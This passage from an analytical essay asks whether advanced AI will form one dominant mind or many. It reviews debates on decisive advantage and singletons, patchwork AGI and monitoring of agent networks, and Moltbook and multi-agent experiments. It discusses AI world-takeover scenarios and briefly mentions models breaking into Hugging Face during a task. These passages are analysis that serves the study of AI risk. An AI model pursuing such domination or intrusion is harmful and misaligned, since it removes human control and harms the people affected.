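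A leader might also decline to use its advantage. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years and didn't take over the world, although von Neumann, among others, reportedly favored striking first. Bostrom thought an AI might behave differently. American officials feared the risks, needed one another's agreement and could be satisfied with less than everything. An AI that always wanted more resources and had no colleagues to persuade would have fewer reasons to hold back.

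Hanson had a more practical objection, which he called "dreams of autarky", meaning self-sufficiency. A modern company depends on millions of outsiders for its food, power, parts and repairs. To dominate the world, an AI project would have to replace those people or keep trading with them, and trade spreads the gains. Yudkowsky answered that a sufficiently intelligent AI could invent a shortcut, such as molecular machines that build almost anything from common materials. Such machines would remove most of Hanson's objection, but nobody has built them, and if they are impossible, even a brilliant AI would still depend on outside suppliers. A post at Econlib sided with Hanson, arguing that observation is a better way to learn about the world than imagination.

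### Local knowledge and the cost of talking

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic argument for dispersal in 1945, writing about central planning. Much of the knowledge an economy needs is local and short-lived. A shipping agent knows which steamer will sail half empty next week, and by the time a ministry has collected that fact, the ship has left. Prices let people use such knowledge without anyone collecting it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing why.

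Hayek argued that a central planner can't gather all the knowledge scattered among many people. Today a central AI could read every shipping schedule in the world before the ships sailed, which removes the part of the problem that came from slow mail and clerical work. It doesn't help with knowledge that nobody has written down, or that exists only after somebody has tried something. A restaurant owner, for example, finds out what customers will pay for a new dish by putting it on the menu. People also hide what they know from a planner who may use it against them, and they will hide it better if they have good AI too.

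Hayek's argument is also about where decisions get made, not who is in charge. A world government could let the market set the price of tin and still be a singleton. Large companies already let local managers set their own budgets.

The effort of coordinating many members is another argument against a single giant system. A group of n members contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 members form 45 pairs and 1,000 form 499,500. If every pair needs a three-minute conversation each week, each member spends 27 minutes a week talking in the group of 10 and about 50 hours in the group of 1,000.

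Human organizations avoid this with hierarchies. If each manager supervises ten people, 1,000 workers need 111 managers and only 1,110 links. But a message between two workers may have to travel up three levels and down three. If each step preserves 90% of what matters, only 53% arrives. The arithmetic explains why large groups don't talk like small ones, but it doesn't rule out large groups. It applies to a loose network of AI agents just as much as to a centralized one, unless the members can use prices or shared records to coordinate without talking.

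Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, argue that thresholds in coordination, as well as the skills of individual models, determine when AI transforms the economy. This is plausible because excellent programmers who keep overwriting each other's work may produce very little. But easier coordination could favor either many minds or one, because it helps separate firms trade and also helps a single firm grow.

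### Services, specialists and patchwork AGI

In 2019 Eric Drexler proposed that superhuman ability would arrive as a large collection of services. Each would do a bounded job, such as translating a contract or designing a valve, with limited time and resources. AI research also consists of jobs like these, so services could design better services. AI as a whole would improve itself without any single system rewriting its own mind or having plans for the world. Somebody who needed a new ability would ask for a new service.

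Critics replied that customers want whole jobs done. The writer Gwern Branwen had argued in 2016 that an AI able to choose its own actions would outperform a tool that waits for a person at each step. Market developments have mostly supported his argument. Companies now sell agents, and the same general model can translate a contract and design a valve. Drexler was right that most tasks would have an end, but this gives less protection than he hoped, since the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face also had a bounded task.

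Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, developed Drexler's idea into a hypothesis about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do. They suggest that AGI may first appear as a patchwork, a network of narrower agents that has this general ability although none of its members does. Their example is a financial report:

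1. Agent A receives the request and divides it up.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C extracts revenue and income from the filings.
4. Agent D writes and runs programs to find trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Common protocols, which let agents from different companies find and use one another, would make such networks easy to assemble. People could also take part. Tomašev and colleagues would still count the network as a weaker form of patchwork AGI if it set the goals and hired humans only for narrow tasks. People would then serve as the network's tools, which is almost the reverse of intelligence amplification.

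The economic argument for many minds is that a top model is too expensive for most work. Suppose it costs $1 per task and a small specialist model costs 5 cents. If the small model can handle nine tasks in ten, sending it those reduces the average price to 14.5 cents, which is a strong incentive to use specialists. But if the top model's price falls to 10 cents, the average saving shrinks from 85.5 cents to 4.5, and many customers won't bother to divide their work. In both cases the hardest tasks go to the top model, so a network of thousands of specialists may depend on one supplier.

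Tomašev and colleagues' argument also relied on gaps in what single models could do. When they wrote, most models could complete only software tasks that would take a person less than three hours. By 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, AI had helped to port a 500,000-line program to another programming language in under two weeks. As single models fill in their own gaps, a patchwork has less to add. A network could still always be a step ahead of its best member, but then AGI may already exist in one model by the time the network reaches it.

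The hypothesis is most useful as a warning to people who test AI. A laboratory that examines one model at a time may never notice what the network can do, and a better division of tasks might suddenly raise the network's abilities. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems no member can solve, and for clusters of agents that stay in constant contact. They also propose keeping the agents' markets partly separate from the real economy and adding checks on individual agents, outside monitoring and regulation. When something goes wrong, it may be hard to tell which of the many participants was responsible.

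The example also has a controller, agent A, which decides what the others do. If B, C and D refused, A could presumably hire replacements. So a patchwork with many parts can still have one decision-maker.

### "Almost certainly wrong"

The boldest case for plurality is *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, March 2026), a short essay that also appeared in *Science*. It describes the traditional singularity as one mind that raises itself to godlike intelligence, and calls this picture "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption".

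They argue that intelligence has always been social. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored knowledge in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept accounts of grain didn't understand what the accounts did for the economy, but the system worked anyway. Language models learn from the record of this activity. According to earlier work by Evans and others, some models reason by staging a debate among several points of view.

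Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next intelligence explosion to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. Agents would copy themselves to work on parts of a problem and recombine afterward, and people would move in and out of mixed teams many times a day. Intelligence would grow "like a city", which is also Hanson's comparison, though he used it to argue that no city suddenly leaves the others behind.

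The essay is a good answer to the idea that a mind could become brilliant in isolation. It also helps explain Yudkowsky's favorite example, humans overtaking chimpanzees. If humans did so largely because they could share what they learned, better individual brains were only part of the reason. But "almost certainly" is much too strong. The prediction begins with the condition that AI "follows the path of previous major evolutionary transitions", and the essay gives little evidence that it must. One person can also come to control knowledge that came from millions of people, as monarchs did with royal libraries.

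The essay attributes the single-mind picture to Vinge and Kurzweil, who are poor examples of it. Vinge included better interfaces and improved human biology among his routes to superhuman intelligence, and he expected minds to keep merging and splitting. Kurzweil expects billions of people to merge with their machines, not one machine to ascend alone. He also writes about the universe eventually "waking up", which sounds more like one mind, but he places this long after the singularity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom would have been better targets because they thought one system might take control, and the essay doesn't discuss their reasons.

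Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) followed in September with a longer essay for the DeepMind Institute, *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*. There they write more cautiously that AGI "may arrive" through societies of agents. In a passage quoted by Neely (2026) in *Agent networks*, they write that an agent "appears singular, but is a multitude" because it is a temporary assembly of models, memories and tools. Minsky had said something similar about children. Such an assembly does have many parts, but it can still compete as one agent if it pursues one goal.

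### Bodies and cities

The main evidence for many minds comes from evolution, but much of it supports the case for one. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, whose work Evans and colleagues cite, noticed that in many of the major evolutionary transitions, things that once reproduced on their own became able to reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Your liver cells, for example, descend from organisms that lived alone, but they can't return to living that way.

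*Evolutionary Transitions to Multicellularity* (Ratcliff, 2026) reports that many-celled life evolved at least 45 times among eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. In laboratory experiments, single-celled organisms have formed groups within 100 to 750 generations, sometimes through one simple mutation that stops yeast cells from separating. It is harder for the group to become a unit that natural selection can act on, and for its cells to start working together as a body. *Our Eukaryotic Moment* (Rao, 2026) describes an earlier and even closer union, in which a bacterium entered a permanent partnership with another cell about two billion years ago and became the mitochondrion, which now supplies energy to nearly all complex life.

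Evans and colleagues emphasize a different kind of transition. Language and writing connected people without taking away their ability to live, reproduce and change sides. The informal forum post *Intuitions towards a theory of agent foundations* (Zyan, 2026) makes the same distinction between cells, which fuse tightly, and human groups, which stay much looser.

It matters whether AI agents are more like cells or citizens. The cells of a body cooperate partly because nearly all of them descend from one fertilized egg and carry the same genes. A liver cell gains nothing by competing with the cells that will pass those genes on. Copies of one AI model resemble cells in this respect, because they start with identical weights. Agents that different companies have trained for different customers are more like citizens. A company made up of copies of one model could therefore become something like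 a single body, while the economy around it remained a society of separate agents.

Evolution offers little support for a singleton, however. Bodies evolved through competition among many groups of cells, and natural selection removed the groups whose cells didn't cooperate. A single system covering the planet would have no competitors, so selection couldn't keep its parts cooperating. The system would need to prevent, by design or by policing, parts of itself from growing at the expense of the whole, as cancers do. Past evolutionary transitions suggest that units become larger and more unified but remain numerous.

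### Copies under one command

The possibility of steering copies centrally is also the best reply to the plural view, and Genewein and colleagues describe it in *From AGI to ASI*. They take seriously the idea that a group of AGIs might become superhuman, just as a research institute can solve problems too broad for any one of its scientists. Such a group might organize itself through auctions and prices, they write, but it could also be highly centralized. Its members might be copies with the same goals, and they could exchange information far faster than people can.

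This affects how many people a leader can talk to directly. A human chief executive would need 25 full working weeks to spend an hour with each of 1,000 employees. An AI chief executive could use copies of itself to hold all 1,000 conversations at once, with no middle managers to distort the messages. Like Patel's mega-Sundar, it would still have to combine what its copies had heard.

Tomašev and colleagues accept the same facts about copies and fast links, and Matija Franklin co-wrote both papers. The disagreement is therefore smaller than the titles suggest. Neither paper rules out markets or central direction. Genewein and colleagues think the useful questions are which form of organization will suit which situation and how people can influence the result.

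They leave open whether a group of copies can be much more intelligent than one copy. Human groups gain from working in parallel and from having members who know different things. Copies can certainly work in parallel, but today's AI "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions, and Genewein and colleagues think that current groups gain mostly from parallel work. If real variety matters, a central controller has a reason to keep different kinds of minds, but it could train those minds itself and remain in control.

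### Would one ruler be safer?

Some people want a singleton whether or not it is likely. Bostrom has argued that unrestrained competition could gradually eliminate everything people value. If AI firms that never rest or play outcompete the ones that do, eventually nothing that enjoys being alive will be left. Only some authority above all the competitors could stop this. In the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky insisted that a mind could be more powerful than any other without being a tyrant that kills people or tells them what to do.

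Naam (2026), in *Two AI Futures to Choose From*, argues against a singleton. Some of the worst catastrophes of the last century came from one person, government or group having too much power, whereas the case for a singleton relies on thought experiments. Naam concludes that supporters of a singleton carry the burden of proof, and that wide access to AI will make the world messy but resilient.

A reader named Rod Deyo replied that diversity isn't automatically good, and asked Naam to imagine a diversity of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. If a million groups each have a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a global disaster, the chance that at least one does is 63% a year. Naam could answer that the same million groups would also be working on defenses. That is a good answer for computer security, where one repair can protect everybody, but a worse one for a new disease.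 On the other hand, a singleton with bad goals needs to appear only once, and nobody would be left to correct it.

History supports Naam less clearly than he believes. The free societies he admires have many parties, firms and newspapers, but each also has one government that enforces the law. A democratic world government would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. The choice between one and many therefore depends on the level of organization. Someone can favor many minds and companies and still want a single authority over dangerous pathogens.

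Evans and colleagues want something like a constitution, in which AI systems with different values check one another. A labor department's AI might audit a company's hiring software for bias, for instance. They say the role matters more than who fills it, just as a court works with any competent judge, attorney and jury. But copies of one model would check one another poorly, so the roles would need different models. Neely also objects that a named person should still be responsible for the whole system.

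The belief that one mind will dominate may also make that outcome more likely. Hanson warned in 2008 that people who believe the winner will take everything have a reason to treat a technology race as total war. Companies and governments that might have shared their results would then keep them secret, and secrecy makes a decisive lead more likely.

### The AI industry of late 2026

Hanson and Yudkowsky's factors are easier to judge now that there is an industry to apply them to.

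| Factor | AI companies in December 2026 | Effect on the leader's margin |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Staff move between companies, and anyone can study a released model's answers | Smaller |
| Shared standards | Models read and write the same languages, and many agents use common protocols | Smaller |
| Dependence on others | The main companies buy from many of the same chip and equipment makers | Smaller |
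| Resources | Few organizations can pay for the largest training runs | Larger over the rest of the world, but not over other rich companies |
| Wins that bring more wins | AI does a growing share of the research on its successors | Larger |
| Exclusive resources | Two companies can't use the same chip at the same time | Larger |

So far the result looks like what Hanson predicted. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have models near the front, and the best models anyone can download are some months behind. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the exponential time hypothesis from both OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude. If one company announced its attempt first, the other could at least learn that a refutation was worth looking for, which is the kind of leak Hanson had in mind.

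The price of reaching a given benchmark score has also fallen, by a factor of between 5 and 13 a year according to estimates that Genewein and colleagues cite. They expect today's abilities to become a commodity sold by interchangeable suppliers. Even if computing costs fell only fourfold a year, a job that costs a billion dollars now would cost about a quarter of a million in six years. They make an exception for conflicts, such as attacks on computer systems, where the better model may win and last year's model is little help at any price. A contest for control of the world would be such a conflict.

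Yudkowsky predicted a gap after AI could improve itself, and people still steer each round, so close rivals today don't refute him. On the hyperbolic curve, a six-month lead also looks unimportant until late. The public gap may be misleading too, because companies have stronger unreleased models and use AI heavily in their own research, a little like UberTool. But UberTool sold almost nothing, while these companies sell access to very capable models and need the money for chips. The trend in the gap is a better test than its present size. If followers catch up or stay the same number of months behind while AI takes over more of the research, Hanson's factors are stronger, and if they fall more months behind, Yudkowsky's are.

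The present industry doesn't look much like Evans's city either. Of the millions of agents at work, many are copies of models from a handful of companies. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) thinks the likely outcome is a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. He would prefer something closer to a well-run market, in which different institutions hold different powers.

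A world with a few sovereigns may be less stable than one with thousands. Three platforms form only three pairs, so they can all reach an agreement much more easily than 1,000 firms can. Yudkowsky's list included binding agreements to share the gains, which would leave the competitors more equal. If the platforms' AIs could inspect one another's programs and confirm that each would keep an agreement, they might be able to make commitments that human governments can't. The result would be a singleton containing several minds, formed without any competitor having to win the race.

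## What has been measured in groups of people and of AI agents

Much of the argument about one mind or many relies on analogies with cities, bodies and companies, but researchers have also run experiments in which groups of people and groups of AI agents work on problems. Most of these experiments test collective intelligence, the weakest of the four senses of "one mind", and a few bear on group agency. None could detect a shared consciousness, and unified control comes up mostly in cases where someone discovers who was running the agents.

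### An IQ for groups

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this with a single factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris, Pentland and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for the same pattern in groups, testing 699 people in two studies. In the first, 40 groups of three spent up to five hours on tasks such as visual puzzles, brainstorming and moral judgments, and then played checkers against a computer. The second had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with a design problem.

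Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the rest. A single factor, which the researchers called c, accounted for 43% of the variation in scores in the first study and 44% in the second. But in a set of five tasks, the largest factor accounts for at least 20% even if the tasks have nothing in common, and 43% corresponds to an average correlation between tasks of about 0.29. At that correlation, a group's brainstorming score would explain only about 8% of the variation in its puzzle score.

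A group's c correlated with its checkers score at 0.52, while its members' average intelligence correlated with that score at only 0.18. Groups had a higher c if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes, if nobody dominated the conversation, and if they included more women, apparently because the women did better on the eye test.

Later studies disagreed about whether groups have a general factor, c. Engel and colleagues found c in groups that could only type to each other (2014) and in groups in Germany and Japan (2015). Barlow and Dennis (2016) tested groups that worked by text chat and didn't find it. In *Smart groups of smart people*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and concluded that individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences between groups. They found no effect of turn-taking or the number of women. Credé and Howardson (2017)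 reanalyzed earlier data and thought the evidence for c was weak.

Two meta-analyses in 2021 reached different conclusions about c. Riedl and colleagues combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found that c was a robust factor, and that the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. Two of the five researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had also worked on the original study. Rowe, Hattie and Hester examined how well c predicted performance on a further task. Across 857 groups the correlation was 0.26, half the figure for checkers in the original study. The correlation for members' average IQ was only 0.06, but not all of the studies had measured IQ. About 80% of the studies were too small to detect such correlations reliably.

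Some groups probably work better than others across many kinds of task, but c is a weaker predictor than it first seemed, and nobody has settled how much of it is just the members' individual intelligence. A c score also doesn't test collective intelligence in the strict sense, because it only ranks groups against one another. A group could come first and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

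### Two million agents and an exam

Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened in January 2026. People set up the agents and write their instructions, and the software wakes each agent every few hours to read, post and comment. Within days, agents were debating their own consciousness and announcing a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. Elon Musk called this "the very early stages of the singularity" (Ning Li, *The Moltbook Illusion*, 2026).

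Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, checked whether more than two million registered agents could do together what none of them could do alone. Their own agents posed as ordinary users and planted three kinds of problem:

- 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions.
- 103 school arithmetic problems with the facts scattered over several comments. One post asked for a basketball player's total points over four years, and separate comments gave her games per year and her points per game.
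- 50 counting games, in which an agent only had to read the last number and post the next one.

The agents answered almost none of the exam questions correctly. They left 98.4% of the questions without any comments. Only four questions (0.19%) received a correct answer in at least one comment, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on three (0.14%). GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, two models that often power Moltbook agents, scored 7.0% and 15.7% when they took the exam alone, even with their reasoning modes turned off.

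These figures understate the agents' intelligence. On the 35 questions that drew any comment, the agents got four right, GPT-5.2 got five and Claude got seven, and differences that small could easily be chance. The arithmetic problems show this more clearly. Ninety-three of the 103 got no reply from outside the experiment, but 11 of the 12 attempts by agents were correct. The agents did worse on the counting games. Thirty-five of the 50 drew no reply, and only six of the 17 comments on the others continued the count correctly.

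So the test mostly measured how rarely agents answer. It had no human comparison, and people would probably show very little collective intelligence too if someone pinned 2,158 exam questions to noticeboards around a city. But the result counts against the hope that a network will become intelligent just by getting big enough, because Vinge's network route needs the nodes to use what the others know, and most of these agents didn't reply.

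The discussions that did occur didn't help outsiders much. Li and colleagues removed the comments that stated an answer, gave the rest to nine AI models and asked them the same 35 questions. Three models did better than before, one did the same and five did worse. No model's score changed by more than four questions.

### Why other studies found more conversation

Two other studies found much more activity on Moltbook. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, counted an average of 6.33 comments per post in roughly the first twelve days. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, followed the site until October and collected 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments.

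| Posts | Source | Share with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Planted exam questions | Superminds Test | 1.6% |
| Planted arithmetic problems | Superminds Test | 10% |
| Planted counting games | Superminds Test | 30% |
| Planted questions about influential users and posts | Li, Li and Zhou | 33% |
| Nearly all posts up to February 8 | Li, Li and Zhou | 81% |
| Posts up to October 6, without those that spam had flooded | De Marzo and colleagues | 44% |

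The first four rows cover only posts that researchers planted, while the last two cover the whole site. A hard exam question gives an agent less to say than a post about its feelings, and hundreds of such questions from one account may look like spam.

Real spam had the opposite effect on the counts. In the data up to February 8, two accounts called EnronEnjoyer and WinWard wrote about 18% of all comments. Ning Li found that these two and a couple of similar accounts mostly commented on new posts with few votes, about 12 minutes after the posts appeared. A script that does this to thousands of posts raises the share that have a comment without starting any conversations. De Marzo and his co-authors removed the posts that bots had flooded, which made up only 0.8% of all posts but held about half of the stored comments.

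An average of six comments per post is also misleading because comments were so unevenly distributed. In the longer data set, 0.5% of posts received about 62% of all comments. The number of active agents on the site also peaked near 124,000 a week and later fell by more than 90%, so a question posted in spring had far fewer possible readers than one posted in the first week after launch.

De Marzo and colleagues emphasize how much the agents resembled people. As on human sites, a few posts got most of the attention, and a ten-hour-old post attracted comments at about a tenth of the rate of a one-hour-old post. But a human discussion with ten times as many comments tends to get about ten times as many upvotes, while one on Moltbook got only about six times as many. Large discussions also grew wider without growing deeper, and their longest chains of replies were usually about three comments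 long. These regularities show that the agents behave like a crowd in some ways, but they are little evidence of whether the crowd thinks, since a few titles also get most of the attention in book sales.

The socialization study comes closer to testing group agency, because it checks whether Moltbook's agents influence one another, as they would if they were developing shared beliefs. After an agent commented on a post, its own later posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones had been. Agents didn't write more of what had earned them upvotes, and the most influential accounts changed from day to day. When the researchers asked 45 times for recommendations of important users or posts, only one request received valid suggestions, and those were inconsistent with one another.

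A couple of weeks is a short time for a society to form, and new human forums might not look much more like societies. Agents can also converge when the setting makes them look at each other's choices. In laboratory experiments that De Marzo and colleagues cite, AI agents coordinated by following the majority, in groups larger than people can usually manage. Moltbook had no rule or institution that required agreement, so it lacked what turns a court or a company into a group agent.

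### Who was posting?

The most famous behavior on Moltbook may have come from people rather than the agents. Security researchers found that its 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each. A flaw also let anyone post as any agent.

Ning Li tried to distinguish the agents' own activity from their owners' influence by looking at when accounts posted. An agent that follows its schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in makes the intervals irregular. Li divided the standard deviation of each account's intervals by their average, so an account that always waited four hours would score 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as signs of an agent acting by itself and scores above 1 as signs of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and 29.9% fell in between.

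Li then looked for the first post in each of six trends that had made headlines. The claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and the cryptocurrency promotions all began with irregular accounts. Talk of "my human" came from suggestions in the site's instructions. The manifestos against humanity began with an account in the middle range, but they became about seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown that forced owners to reconnect their agents by hand. The origin of the supposed secret languages was unclear.

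None of the six trends clearly began with an autonomous agent, but this is weak evidence against autonomous origins. Timing could classify only four of the originators, and four accounts picked at random from those Li classified would have about an even chance of including no clearly autonomous ones. An agent might also post irregularly because its computer was off at night. Li had no accounts of known status to test the method on, and the timing scores didn't match other possible signs of human involvement, such as promotional language. The shutdown evidence for the manifestos is better, though a fashion can also fade by itself in two days.

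*Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) offers a partial counterexample. It studies three agents whose posts carry machine signatures that, in Lewis's view, rule out a human puppeteer. The agents described their own files and limits, drew conclusions from them and changed how they operated. They also put human culture to practical use. For example, Islamic scholars judge a saying of the Prophet by the chain of people who passed it on, and the agents adapted this method to decide which software and memories to trust. Lewis deliberately leaves consciousness aside. Three selected cases can show that some agents did this without a person typing for them, but not how common it was.

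Li's study is therefore mainly evidence about unified control, at a very small scale. One person with a script could create what looks like a movement of thousands of agents, and researchers can't tell the two apart by counting accounts.

### Teams that somebody designed

Companies usually give their agents roles and a shared task rather than leaving them to chat. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. In independent teams, the agents worked apart and a program joined their answers. Centralized teams had a coordinator, decentralized teams debated, and hybrid teams had a coordinator and also debated. The researchers used models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave each team about the same total computing budget as a single agent.

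Averaged over everything, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. That average hides enormous differences:

| Task | Best team, compared with one agent | Worst team, compared with one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

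Financial analysis is easy to divide. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the company's filings and a third looks at its operations. With a coordinator, the success rate rose from 35% to 63% on the same budget, which is decent evidence of collective intelligence.

In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before. A single agent could build a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting it. In a team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. Separate agents for the first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages between agents used up computing that the team needed for reasoning.

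Teams also helped less on tasks that a single agent already did well. When a single agent's success rate was above roughly 45%, adding agents tended to reduce performance. The study's statistical model chose the best arrangement for 87% of new cases but explained only about 37% of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing an arrangement than at predicting how well it will perform.

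The study reports that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and that a coordinator reduces this to 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams succeeded on 37% of tasks on average and single agents on about 47%, so the teams failed roughly 1.2 times as often. A coordinator helps by checking members' work before it goes into the final answer, whereas an independent team passes on each member's mistakes.

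These experiments used at most four agents, and the models are now over a year old. Better models will push more tasks above the 45% mark, where a team adds little, but people will also give those models harder tasks. A company that cares about quality can also give the team a larger budget than Kim and colleagues allowed.

### More than a collection?

A team can do well even if its members never take each other into account, as when ten people pick apples from ten different trees. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) devised a test of whether agents in a group do take each other into account. Each agent chose a number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't talk, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

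This is hard for identical agents because if the total is too high and they all lower their numbers, it will probably end up too low. The group does better if some members make large changes while others keep their numbers the same, but nobody can tell them which to do.

Riedl looked for synergy, which is information that a group has as a whole but its members don't have separately. Suppose two people each toss a coin, and a lamp lights up only if the results differ. Knowing both results tells you whether the lamp is lit, but knowing only one doesn't help you predict it. Riedl tested whether the agents' choices taken together predicted what would happen next better than their separate choices did.

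Groups with no special instructions showed synergy over time but little useful coordination. Giving each agent a personality made the agents take consistently different roles. When Riedl also told them to think about what the others might do, the roles began to complement one another and serve the shared goal. Comparisons with groups that couldn't coordinate suggested that the method itself didn't produce this result.

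The last of these groups had moved some way toward being a group agent, because its members adjusted to each other to reach a common goal. But Riedl set that goal, and the group could hardly have chosen another. The measure resembles Tononi's Φ, since both measure something in the whole that is missing from the parts. But it isn't a test of consciousness, and Riedl avoids attributing humanlike thought to the agents. The uninstructed groups also show that synergy isn't always useful, just as two drivers who keep swerving the same way to avoid each other are responding closely to one another but still blocking each other's path.

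### What more agents can buy

How much time a team can save depends on how much of the work it can divide. The computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed this out in 1967, and his argument became Amdahl's law. If a share p of a job can be divided equally among n workers, the job gets done faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − p + p/n).

Suppose a report takes one agent 100 hours. A team can share the 80 hours of reading, but one agent has to do the 20 hours of planning and writing. Eight agents would finish in 30 hours and 80 agents in 21. Even a million agents would need just over 20 hours, so no team can be more than five times as fast as one agent.

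The law is optimistic because it assumes that coordination is free. If each agent adds half an hour of coordination, the total time is

20 + 80/n + n/2 hours.

The best team now has 12 or 13 agents and takes about 33 hours. A team of 160 takes as long as one agent working alone and costs far more.

Real teams can quickly reach the expensive part of this curve. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents building web applications. Token use per agent was lowest in teams of around eight and rose in larger teams, while the team's total kept growing. The title refers to a 1975 book in which the engineer Fred Brooks warned that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Tokens measure cost rather than speed, however, so a customer in a hurry might still pay for a ninth agent. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, teams needed 1.6 to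 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance.

Naam uses evidence of this kind to argue that the main benefit of adding agents is speed. He writes that more agents can solve many problems faster, but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. If he is right, even a billion copies of today's models might not keep making the breakthroughs needed for a runaway increase in intelligence.

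The distinction is useful, but the results on financial analysis don't fit it well, because those teams got more answers right with the same budget and so gained more than speed. Speed can also turn into ability. Suppose one attempt at a proof has a 1% chance of success and a computer can check the result. Three hundred independent attempts then have a 95% chance of producing a proof. Somebody who saw only the proof would conclude that the system was much more intelligent than one agent. But if all the agents lack an idea that the proof needs, their chance may be zero, and extra copies won't help.

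This example also supports Naam's point about diminishing returns. If a single attempt is ten times less likely to solve a problem, solving it takes about ten times as many attempts. Each such step in difficulty therefore takes several times as many attempts as all the earlier steps combined. If nobody can check the answers, a thousand attempts may only produce candidate answers and disagreement about which is correct.

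Naam's forecast for a billion agents extrapolates many orders of magnitude beyond experiments with small numbers of agents, and he admits that there is less data than he would like. His view that a runaway will need conceptual breakthroughs, and that parallel agents are bad at producing them, is an expectation rather than a measurement.

The feedback loop still depends heavily on parallel work. Economists' estimates of the loop included an exponent, λ, for how much extra researchers speed up progress, and its average value was 1.40. If doubling the number of AI researchers made progress only 20% faster, λ would be about 0.26. With everything else unchanged, r would fall to less than a fifth of the estimate, far below the level needed for a runaway. Epoch AI adds in *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that history may be a poor guide here. Research has usually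 been limited more by a lack of people and money than by the difficulty of dividing the work, but this could change if automation suddenly supplied millions of researchers.

### A debate inside one model

One alternative to connecting more agents is to have a single model argue with itself. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) argues that some models already do. (This is a different Kim from the one who tested agent teams, and the Evans who later predicted a social intelligence explosion is a co-author.) Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers found many more questions and answers, changes of perspective, disagreements and reconciliations in these texts than in the output of ordinary chat models. They also used another AI model to label the different voices in the texts, and by its labels the reasoning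 models' voices varied more in personality and expertise.

This correlation could arise simply because hard problems produce long, argumentative texts. The researchers therefore intervened in a small reasoning model. They found a pattern of activity in the model associated with surprise in conversation, as when a speaker says "Oh!" They strengthened that pattern while the model tried to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on other numbers. Its accuracy rose from about 27% to about 55%.

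They also trained models by rewarding only correct answers, and conversational habits still became more common. Models that had first practiced on dialogues learned faster during this training than models that had first practiced on monologues.

This is good evidence that something in the conversational style improves reasoning, but weaker evidence that the improvement comes from having several points of view. A model that writes "Oh!" may stop to check its last step, and checking helps even with only one point of view. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to make a model check itself more often without changing its voice, then measure how much of the gain remained.

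"Society" is a fair description of the text, where anyone can count the questions and disagreements, but it is closer to a metaphor when applied to the model. All the voices come from the same weights, and none has private memories or could refuse to take part. A playwright may work out an idea better by writing a quarrel between two characters, but is still one playwright. Minsky could reply that the playwright is also many simpler parts, but that is true of any mind, whether or not it stages debates. The study bears on how one agent might get some of the benefits of collective intelligence. It doesn't show that the agent contains several others and has no bearing on whether any of them is conscious.

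Replies are also more dependable among the voices in a reasoning model than they were among most Moltbook agents, because the model can read the earlier lines of the debate when it writes each new one.
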